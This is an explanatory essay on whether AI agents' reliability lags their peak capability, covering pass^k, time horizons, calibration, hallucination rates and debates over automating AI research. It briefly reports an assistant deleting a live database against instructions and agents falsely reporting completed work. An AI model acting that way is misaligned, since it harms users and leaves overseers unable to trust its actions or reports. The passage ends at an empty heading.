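# Slow progress in AI reliability and hallucination, and whether it holds back automation and AI research

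## What reliability means and how it differs from peak capability

Sceptics of rapid change from AI think that the reliability of AI systems improves more slowly than their peak capability. They also think AI will need near-perfect reliability before it can automate most work or greatly speed up AI research, so how soon either happens depends on how fast reliability improves.

Both claims concern language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt, and the systems that companies build on them. Peak capability is what such a system can do in its best attempts, and reliability is how dependably it performs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Under that definition, a reliable system gives the same result on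 repeated runs, remains stable under small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and causes only limited harm when it does. Proving a hard theorem once demonstrates a system's capability, but not how often it would get through a day of routine bookkeeping without a mistake.

Much of the interest in this question comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced systems. A developer that automated their work could run enough AI copies in parallel to match millions more researchers, and those copies would help build better systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI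 and Anthropic have warned that automating AI research could start such a loop, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

### Agents and repeated attempts

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code terminal or an airline's booking system, over many steps to complete a task. Software called a harness passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. An agent can use a reasoning model, and the two terms often apply to the same product.

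These systems can give different replies to the same prompt. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software samples from those probabilities, so two runs on the same task can diverge at an early word and produce different results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to test customer service agents. It keeps the request and the database the same across runs, so only the sampled wording of the agent and of a simulated customer varies. An agent therefore has a success rate on each task, and a single pass or fail is one sample from it.

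Two measures describe what happens over several draws. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pass^k, read "pass hat k". If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With k = 1 the two are the same number. As k grows, pass@k climbs towards 100% on any task that the agent can do at all, while pass^k falls towards zero on any task that it sometimes gets wrong.

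### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both score 90% on an ordinary test.

A and B score very differently over eight attempts. A's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Its chance of failing all eight attempts at a task is one in a hundred million, so its pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. B scores 90% on both measures because repeating a task never changes its result. Real agents fall between the two. For example, an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%.

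A firm that wants an agent to process insurance claims would probably buy B. B's failures repeat, so a trial period will show which kinds of claim it gets wrong. If staff can recognise those claims as they come in, the firm can send them to a person and stop checking the rest. A may fail on any claim, so staff have to keep reviewing all of them, and if a review takes nearly as long as the work itself, the firm saves very little.

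A researcher looking for a faster algorithm, by contrast, can have A write eight versions, test them all, and keep one that passes. This works because A has some chance of succeeding at any task. B will fail on the same tenth of her problems however often she runs it, and those may well be the ones she most wants solved.

Her preference for A depends entirely on the test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. Without the oracle, she has eight versions, perhaps seven good and one bad, and cannot tell which is which. The checker need not be perfect. If it accepts every correct result and one in ten wrong results, and she reruns A until it accepts something, about 1.1% of what she keeps will be wrong, down from 10%.

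Pass@k can give a high score to a system that rarely works. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one chosen face. The die has a 99.4% chance of passing at least once in 100 throws (its pass@100), but it fails on 95% of throws. Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, would still use pass@k for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop.

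An evaluator can't work out either measure from the average score alone, and so has to run each task several times. Raising 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, which is right for A but badly wrong for B. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate for pass@k is one minus the share of sets in which every run failed. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formulas gives biased estimates, as Chen and colleagues show for pass@k, and the same is true for pass^k. With ten runs per task, this shortcut would put A's pass^8 at 55% on average instead of 43%, because a lucky ten out of ten raises the estimate by more than an unlucky eight out of ten lowers it.

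### Nines and time horizons

Engineers count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The step from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a chart of success rates, although it removes nine of every ten failures. Agent A has one nine. To succeed on eight attempts in a row 99% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 99.87% of single attempts, which is nearly three nines. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which amounts to nine nines for each hour flown.

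A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, publishes both versions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses agents' results on more than a hundred software tasks to predict the success rate at each task length.

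A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR would expect the agent to fail half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours, nor does it measure how long the agent itself takes. The same agent's 80% horizon will be shorter, and its 99% horizon shorter still, so a rise in the 50% horizon does not by itself show how fast the stricter horizons are changing.

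### Confidence

An unreliable system is much easier to work with if it gives warning of its failures. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group an agent's tasks by stated confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. A smaller average gap means better calibration.

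Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. It is measured here as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence.

Calibration lets a manager forecast how many errors an agent will make, while discrimination lets her identify which outputs are wrong. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. If agent A reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which outputs to check. If agent B reports 60% confidence on every task it will complete and 50% on every task it will fail, it is badly calibrated, because everything marked 60% succeeds and everything marked 50% fails. Yet a manager who accepts only outputs marked above 55% will never accept a bad result.

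### Hallucination and its two rates

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Unlike an error that is obvious on sight, it does damage because people can believe it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research full of invented cases that they had believed were real.

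*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as a special case of error. Researchers often distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. For example, miscounting the Ds in a word the user typed is an intrinsic hallucination, while inventing a birthday for a real person is an extrinsic one.

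The alternative to guessing is abstention: declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking an abstention earns the same zero as a falsehood. Anyone interested in hallucination therefore has to count the two separately, and there is more than one way to turn the counts into a rate. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Then

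wrong-answer share = i / (c + p + i + a)

conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The wrong-answer share is the fraction of all questions to which the model gives a false answer. The conditional rate is the fraction of the questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a false answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. The wrong-answer share therefore equals the conditional rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), where accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

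Both are called the hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term for the wrong-answer share, while *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, uses it for the conditional rate. OpenAI compares two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The wrong-answer shares of 75% and 26% correspond to conditional rates of 99% and 33%.

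In that pair both measures favour the same model. They can also point in opposite directions, as in this invented case of 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong-answer share | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Newer | 70 | 24 | 6 | 24% | 80% |

The newer model has better recall, so there are fewer questions it can get wrong, but it guesses far more often on those that remain. It is therefore less likely than the older model to give a false answer to a random question, and more likely to give one when the question is beyond its knowledge. A company that replaced it with the older, more cautious model would improve the conditional rate but worsen the wrong-answer share.

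### Errors of knowledge, errors of execution and false reports

An agent can go wrong without stating anything false. It makes an error of knowledge when it has a fact wrong, such as the fee for changing a ticket. It makes an error of execution when it has the facts available but takes the wrong action, for example by refunding the wrong item, skipping a step, or running a command it should not. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

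A false report of completed work is another kind of failure. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database, which the message doesn't prove.

These failures call for different remedies. A search tool can supply a missing fact, but it won't help an agent that refunds the wrong item. Testing catches many execution errors if somebody runs the tests. False reports do disproportionate harm because people use an agent's report to decide whether to check its work. The remedy is to inspect the outcome directly, as Yao and colleagues do when they compare the final state of the database with the correct one. They concede that this check can miss rule violations. An agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit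 confirmation and still receive full marks.

### What a single score hides

Most tests report the average of right-or-wrong marks as their main score. Marking this way loses information, because an abstention, a badly formatted date and a deleted database can all get the same zero. Averaging then discards which tasks failed and whether they fail every time, which is why agents A and B tie. The score also leaves out how confident an agent said it was.

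A single score can hide important differences between models, even when its formula penalizes false answers. The Omniscience Index of Jackson and colleagues is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), so a false answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, and so does a model that answers everything and gets half of it wrong, though no one would use the two in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score but leave safety out of it, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look close to perfect in an average.

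## The case that unreliability will slow automation and AI research

The best-known version of the sceptical argument comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but took decades to do it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a related case. Put together from these and other sceptics, the argument has six steps:

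1. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, reward success on a single try.
2. An AI system that works without supervision has to succeed nearly every time.
3. Reliability improves more slowly than peak capability.
4. Nobody can predict which outputs contain the remaining errors, so people have to check all of them.
5. Checking uses up most of the time that the AI saves.
6. Research is a long chain of steps that depend on one another, so the same limit applies when AI systems do AI research.

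Kapoor and Narayanan argue for versions of the first five. The sixth draws more on an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that a language model's errors compound as its output gets longer. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss what might slow AI research, including the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, but they don't list unreliable agents.

The first two steps are mostly conceptual. An average score doesn't measure consistency, and "without supervision" means that nobody is there to catch a mistake, although how close to "every time" a system must come depends on how serious its mistakes are. The claims about slow gains, unpredictable errors and expensive checking are empirical, and each could be true of some jobs but not others. The step about research is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Research clearly has stages that depend on earlier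 ones, but an error spreads only if nobody catches it, and how often that happens has to be measured.

### The capability-reliability gap

Kapoor and Narayanan call the gap between peak capability and reliability the "capability-reliability gap". They attribute it to how systems learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improved the software. But this took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could extend the trials only a little at a time. Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years on self-driving, describes a similar "demo-to-product gap" in an interview that strangecosmos quotes in *Self-driving cars aren’t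 nearly a solved problem*.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a milder form of the problem for agents that book travel or answer customers. A wrong booking does far less harm than a crash, but it is still too expensive for a firm to let an agent learn by making thousands of such mistakes.

They also think benchmarks hide the gap, because the work that is easiest to score is the least like professional work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which relies heavily on memorised knowledge. Preparing a legal filing has no single right answer and is much harder to mark. A tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help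 in practice. Both cases are good reasons to distrust test scores, but they show tests measuring the wrong thing, which is a different problem from an agent succeeding on one run and failing on the next.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan address that second fault in *New Paper* (2026), an essay that accompanies their tests of agents. In those tests, reliability rose only modestly over 18 months while accuracy rose substantially. They think an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting needs to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable before its reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there.

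They also say they could be wrong, because their choice of measures involves some judgement and a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each extra nine of reliability to be about as hard to gain as the one before.

The assumption that every nine of reliability takes the same effort is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it implies that steady effort cuts the failure rate tenfold at regular intervals. Whether this is slow depends on whether the interval is six months or ten years, which the essay doesn't estimate.

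### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, at about sixteen hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart because it could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), replied that this was true only at 50% success. The same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% success, and more if it required 95%. Nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether progress at those levels will continue. Marcus regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI, so he thinks the chart leaves out what matters most.

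Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised. One of the original METR study's main authors had already complained in a January note (METR, 2026) that people overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

However, the lack of data at 99% doesn't show that the 99% horizon is growing more slowly. Marcus himself describes METR's 80% curve as having the same general shape as the 50% curve, at a much lower level. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and both double every four months. The 80% horizon then reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does, which is a short and constant delay. The sceptical argument depends on the delay being much longer at 99%, or continuing to grow, and there are no measurements at 99% to test either possibility.

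Marcus has other objections that don't depend on the success rate. METR's chart covers only software tasks, and the longest take a day or two, whereas a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from attaching models to conventional tools such as code interpreters and verification programs, which work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. If he's right, progress in most office work would be slower than the chart suggests. The argument applies less to AI research, because so much of that work is writing and running code.

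### Assisting a person and acting alone

An AI system can be less reliable when a person reviews its output first. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where the system assists a person, from automation, where it acts alone. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name is annoying, while an agent that runs an industrial plant erratically is unacceptable. According to the summary of findings from Princeton, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably on the rest is unacceptable for automating customer service or database management, though moderate reliability may be enough in a coding assistant.

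The consequences of an error matter too. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) is a published conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. There, Narayanan said he found tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online. He thought this was because a report-writing tool doesn't take costly actions in the world.

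Having to check an agent's work limits how much time it saves. Suppose a person needs ten hours to write a report. An agent drafts it, she spends three hours checking the draft, and one draft in ten is so bad that she has to write the report herself. On average she spends four hours per report and saves six. If the agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, her average drops only to 3.1 hours, because she still checks every draft. To save most of the remaining time she has to stop checking, and she can do that only once failures are rare enough, or minor enough, to let through.

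Now suppose that checking takes nine hours, perhaps because she has to trace every figure to its source. The same agent saves her no time at a 10% failure rate and less than an hour at 1%. She gets nearly all of the benefit only when she can trust the draft without checking it.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that requiring a person to approve every action "greatly diminishes the benefits of automation". They expect firms that require this either to end up with people approving everything without looking or to lose out to competitors with less safe systems. Either way, unreliability makes adoption more dangerous but not necessarily slower. But they also argue that careless companies do worse in the market, citing self-driving cars. Waymo, which had the best safety record of the four companies they compare, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However,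 car crashes are public and easy to attribute, which may not be true of a wrong figure in a report.

Kapoor and Narayanan also regard checking everything as an extreme form of oversight. A firm can instead audit an agent periodically, use monitoring software that alerts a person when something looks unusual, restrict the agent's access, or make its actions reversible. They therefore don't need the fourth step in its strict form, and their proposals weaken it. If a firm can easily undo an agent's mistakes, it can leave many of them until somebody notices.

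### Three conclusions of different strength

The modest conclusion is that unreliability slows adoption. This follows fairly directly from the claims about unsupervised work, slow gains and expensive checking, and requires no view about AI research. But it is hard to separate the effect of unreliability from everything else that slows adoption, since even reliable technology can spread slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan note that electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

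Nathan Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap*, in Arachne Mag, starts from the observation that AI has had almost no visible effect on the economy, but he grants that the slow redesign of workflows is a leading explanation. Rabanser and colleagues likewise call the reliability gap one of several possible reasons for the small effect. Small economic effects are therefore weak evidence about reliability in particular.

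The conclusion that unreliability will delay a speed-up of AI research is stronger, because it also depends on the sixth step and therefore on the claim that research errors are hard to catch. Many of the other obstacles to adoption are also weaker inside an AI company, which can have its own staff try a new agent without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. Cotra worries about a company that puts little effort into products and uses its systems for AI research instead. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would do little to rule that out.

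Some sceptics argue that unreliability will only delay automation. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks that the gap between capability and reliability protects people from an AI takeover "for now anyway", but he expects the gap to close. He describes how Waymo spent more than a decade developing its self-driving cars before it opened its driverless service to the public. By June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

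Slow gains in reliability can't establish the strongest conclusion, that no intelligence explosion will happen at all, because they would still eventually reach the level needed for one. That conclusion requires either that reliability never reach that level or that some separate obstacle prevent an explosion.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject a fast takeoff, mostly for reasons other than unreliability. In their 2025 essay, they allow that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might speed up progress in AI methods without limit. They think the effects on society would still be gradual, because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), restates the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain lies between capability and impact. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for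 us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future impacts look very different from past ones.

Narayanan went further in a September 2026 note about Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now does. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that none of these guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will do whatever work between tasks nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

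In the same note, he sets aside the weaknesses in creativity and judgement that his own group found in research agents, because developers might fix them soon. His case against an explosion would therefore hold even if agents were perfectly reliable, and evidence that today's agents are unreliable adds little to it.

### What would count against the argument

In the 2025 conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his mind. He said it would be "a big shift" if a general-purpose personal assistant arrived in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. He would find it "super convincing" if a small engineering team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also be swayed if developers produced a real-world skill mostly in the lab, such as driving or drafting a legal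 complaint after talking to the client. This would undermine his explanation of the gap, which is that agents have to learn from costly experience in real workplaces. He added that a long delay was the most likely outcome but "not logically required".

These tests mainly concern adoption. The one most relevant to AI research was Cotra's suggestion to look inside the AI companies. Narayanan said it would substantially change his views if they were letting AI systems lead teams, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. Anthropic's chart offers a partial look inside one company. The chart's top level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, stood at 0% in September 2026.

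Marcus guesses that Mythos will score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can complete. A much higher score would count against him, but a low score would support an argument about reliability only if the agent sometimes succeeded when it repeated the jobs it had failed. Running each job once can't show whether it would.

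## The case that reliability catches up or matters less than it seems

People who expect rapid change from AI have two replies to the sceptics, and either could be right without the other. The first is that reliability follows capability after a delay, so a few model generations from now agents will nearly always succeed at tasks they complete half the time today. The second is that even if individual agents stay unreliable for years, developers can combine them into reliable systems using tests, retries, voting and review, and that AI research suits this approach unusually well.

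### Reliability as capability with a delay

The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on the delay in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord started from METR's time horizons and supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in the time a human would need. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

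0.5^(t / T50)

and the longest task it completes with probability p is

T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If all the horizons double at the same pace, each stricter one trails the 50% horizon by a fixed time. Ord used the doubling time of seven months that METR had found. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at about four months now, which shortens every delay in proportion:

| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
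|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 66 months | 38 months |

Each further nine of reliability takes 23 months at the slower pace and 13 months at the faster one. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect each nine to be about as hard to gain as the last, so they may disagree with Ord more about the speed of progress than about its shape.

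These delays are probably too short. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. On tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, which determine the 90% and 99% horizons, they therefore succeed less often than his first model predicts.

But a longer delay can still be constant. Ord pointed out in the first essay that if developers cut an agent's failure rate by the same factor at every stage of a task, every horizon lengthens by that factor, whatever the pattern of failures. In the METR data he used, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Anthropic also says the trend looks the same at 80%. This is decent evidence that the delay is constant up to 80% reliability, but the dispute is about the second and third nines, 99% and 99.9%.

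The gap between the tasks a model can do half the time and those it can do 99% of the time can look enormous even if it amounts to a constant delay. Anthropic credits Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, with 12-hour tasks. Its main text says models can "reliably complete" these, but a footnote gives the success rate as 50%. On Ord's first model, the same system would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody should leave it alone with anything longer. But if the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling at its present pace, its successors will do 12-hour tasks 99% of the time in 2028. If the doubling slows to once a year, the wait grows from two years to six.

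Some forecasters think 80% reliability is enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. One reason for the change was that, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% horizon he thinks such a system needs from three years to one. He and his co-authors don't claim a constant delay, but if a coder can fail at one year-long project in five and still replace the engineers, the 99% horizon matters much less.

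Kokotajlo also argues that the coder doesn't need to handle the longest tasks at first, as long as it improves fast enough to keep its horizon ahead of the tasks it faces. His colleague Eli Lifland, whose own median is mid-2030, wrote in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog that he didn't fully understand this argument.

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may also develop "research taste", the judgement needed to choose problems and know which results to trust, after a delay. AI systems once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and later became good at both. That's possible for research taste too, but the examples include only skills that AI systems eventually learned and leave out the ones they still fail at.

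One can accept the first reply without expecting an intelligence explosion. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, argues against one in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, but he predicts that within a few years AI will be 95% reliable at many things it now gets right 1–5% of the time. He expects AI to get better at many separate tasks, each more expensive to solve than the last. A 95% success rate still means one failure in every twenty attempts, far more than the sceptics say unsupervised work allows.

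### The redundancy objection

A bolder claim is that reliability doesn't need separate study, because any sufficiently capable agent will be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix. An agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent because it always succeeds, and perfectly calibrated because it can truthfully report certainty every time. Similarly, a classifier that never makes a mistake can't be unfair to any group.

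They answer that the argument is correct at the limit but "practically vacuous". Agents are far from perfect on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Two agents with the same accuracy, such as agents A and B, can differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them. An agent can also do well on a test as written but badly when someone rewords the requests.

This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't refute the constant-delay reply. Harder tests keep agents' scores below 100% without making existing jobs harder. Changing a flight will be much the same task in 2028, and an agent that succeeds at it 99.9% of the time can take it over even if it fails half of the tests researchers are using by then.

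A highly accurate agent must also be fairly consistent, even if its accuracy is below 100%. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and then average over tasks. If the agent's overall accuracy is a, this average can't fall below (2a − 1)². The minimum is only 0.16 at 70% accuracy, so agents with that accuracy can differ widely in consistency. It rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. As accuracy approaches 100%, measuring consistency separately therefore adds less and less information. Accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar minimum for stability under rewording, or for an agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong.

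### Reliable systems from unreliable agents

The best case for the second reply is Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It focuses on tasks where an agent can easily check its own progress. The agent writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests, fixes whatever failed, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't decide the outcome. The agents still get confused and make bad decisions, but they can correct these in later rounds, so mistakes "usually aren't critical".

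Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He spent one to two hours writing instructions, and the agents then did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They often chose poor priorities and stopped too early, so he had to nudge them to keep going. They also wrote low-quality code. They still made progress despite these problems because they could keep iterating.

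He estimates that by March 2026 public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times. He thinks an agent that can notice and repair all its own mistakes can complete tasks of any length, so horizons should grow faster and faster as agents get closer to that ability.

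However, he expects the 90% horizon on such tasks to be only hours or days at the end of 2026. So far, then, checking has mostly let agents make progress for much longer, but it hasn't made the finished product reliable enough for a customer to accept without checking it themselves.

How much retries help depends on both the checker and the agent. A checker that let through one in ten wrong results was enough to cut agent A's errors to about 1%. If an agent succeeds only 5% of the time, about two thirds of the results the same checker accepts will be wrong. The first reply therefore partly supports the second, because better agents can work with less accurate checkers.

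Code that passes human-written tests can still need a lot of work, because tests of whether the core of a program works don't cover everything its maintainers care about. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff reviewed 15 code changes by an agent from early 2025. They estimated that the changes that had passed human-written tests would still need 26 minutes of work on average, and at least 15 minutes each, before a project could accept them. The agent is old, though, and the sample is tiny.

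A second model can catch some of the remaining errors. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company later calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because its engineers had missed all of those bugs. People still review code at Anthropic too, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck, as the sceptics would predict.

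### How well AI research suits this approach

Greenblatt thinks that little of the research AI companies now do is easy to check, even though much AI research is code and many of its results are scores. Most of the companies' research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and how to read the results. His examples of work that is easy enough to check include writing fast versions of precisely specified experiments, building internal tools, and trying out prompts or harnesses where a cheap test already exists. When he asked agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and at deciding which ones to pursue.

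He thinks agents that excelled only at work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas would speed up AI research moderately, until something else held it back. He still raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. One consideration is that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre research taste could still speed it up a lot.

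A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* said agents may do well on these projects partly because the projects are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter would expect less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a giant team of people who each knew little about the whole.

Lambert doubts that the important parts of AI research have "simple forms of verification". A researcher can easily check whether a change lowers a model's training error, but he doesn't think this is what limits progress. While training a model called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily improving a score.

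The example also supports the other side, because the team could measure the improvement once they had the idea, even though the idea was hard to predict. A laboratory that can run more experiments will make more lucky finds. Anthropic similarly argues that breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Relying on many experiments works less well when each one is a large training run, since nobody can afford to repeat one eight times and keep the best result.

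People who model an intelligence explosion generally don't rely on tests and retries alone. Lambert's essay criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, which a commenter under the essay defended. The commenter explained that superhuman coding agents in the scenario speed up AI research only about fivefold, and thought a threefold speed-up was more likely. The speed-up reaches 25-fold only with systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data that Lambert describes.

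Researchers at Forethought guess, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. But these estimates assume AI systems have already fully automated AI research, so they don't show whether unreliable agents can get that far.

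### Where the three positions divide

The sceptics and the holders of the two replies disagree about six questions of fact:

1. Does reliability lag behind capability, and by how much? A steady delay of two or three years would support the first reply, and a delay that grows with each generation of models would support the sceptics.
2. Do errors compound over a long task? They do if one early mistake ruins everything after it, but much less if agents notice and repair their mistakes, as Greenblatt reports in software.
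3. Can developers get rid of hallucination? If they can't, a model that reviews another model's work may invent facts of its own.
4. What does each extra nine cost? Ord's first model implies about a year of progress at the current pace. Retries and votes might buy nines sooner with more computing, unless the agents all make the same mistakes.
5. Which work needs near-perfect reliability before AI can do it unsupervised? Even a very long delay would hold back little automation if the answer is only a few dangerous or heavily regulated jobs.
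6. How much error can AI research tolerate? A failed experiment may cost only some computing time, but a wrong result that everyone believes can misdirect months of work.

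## Whether agents have become more dependable as they became more capable

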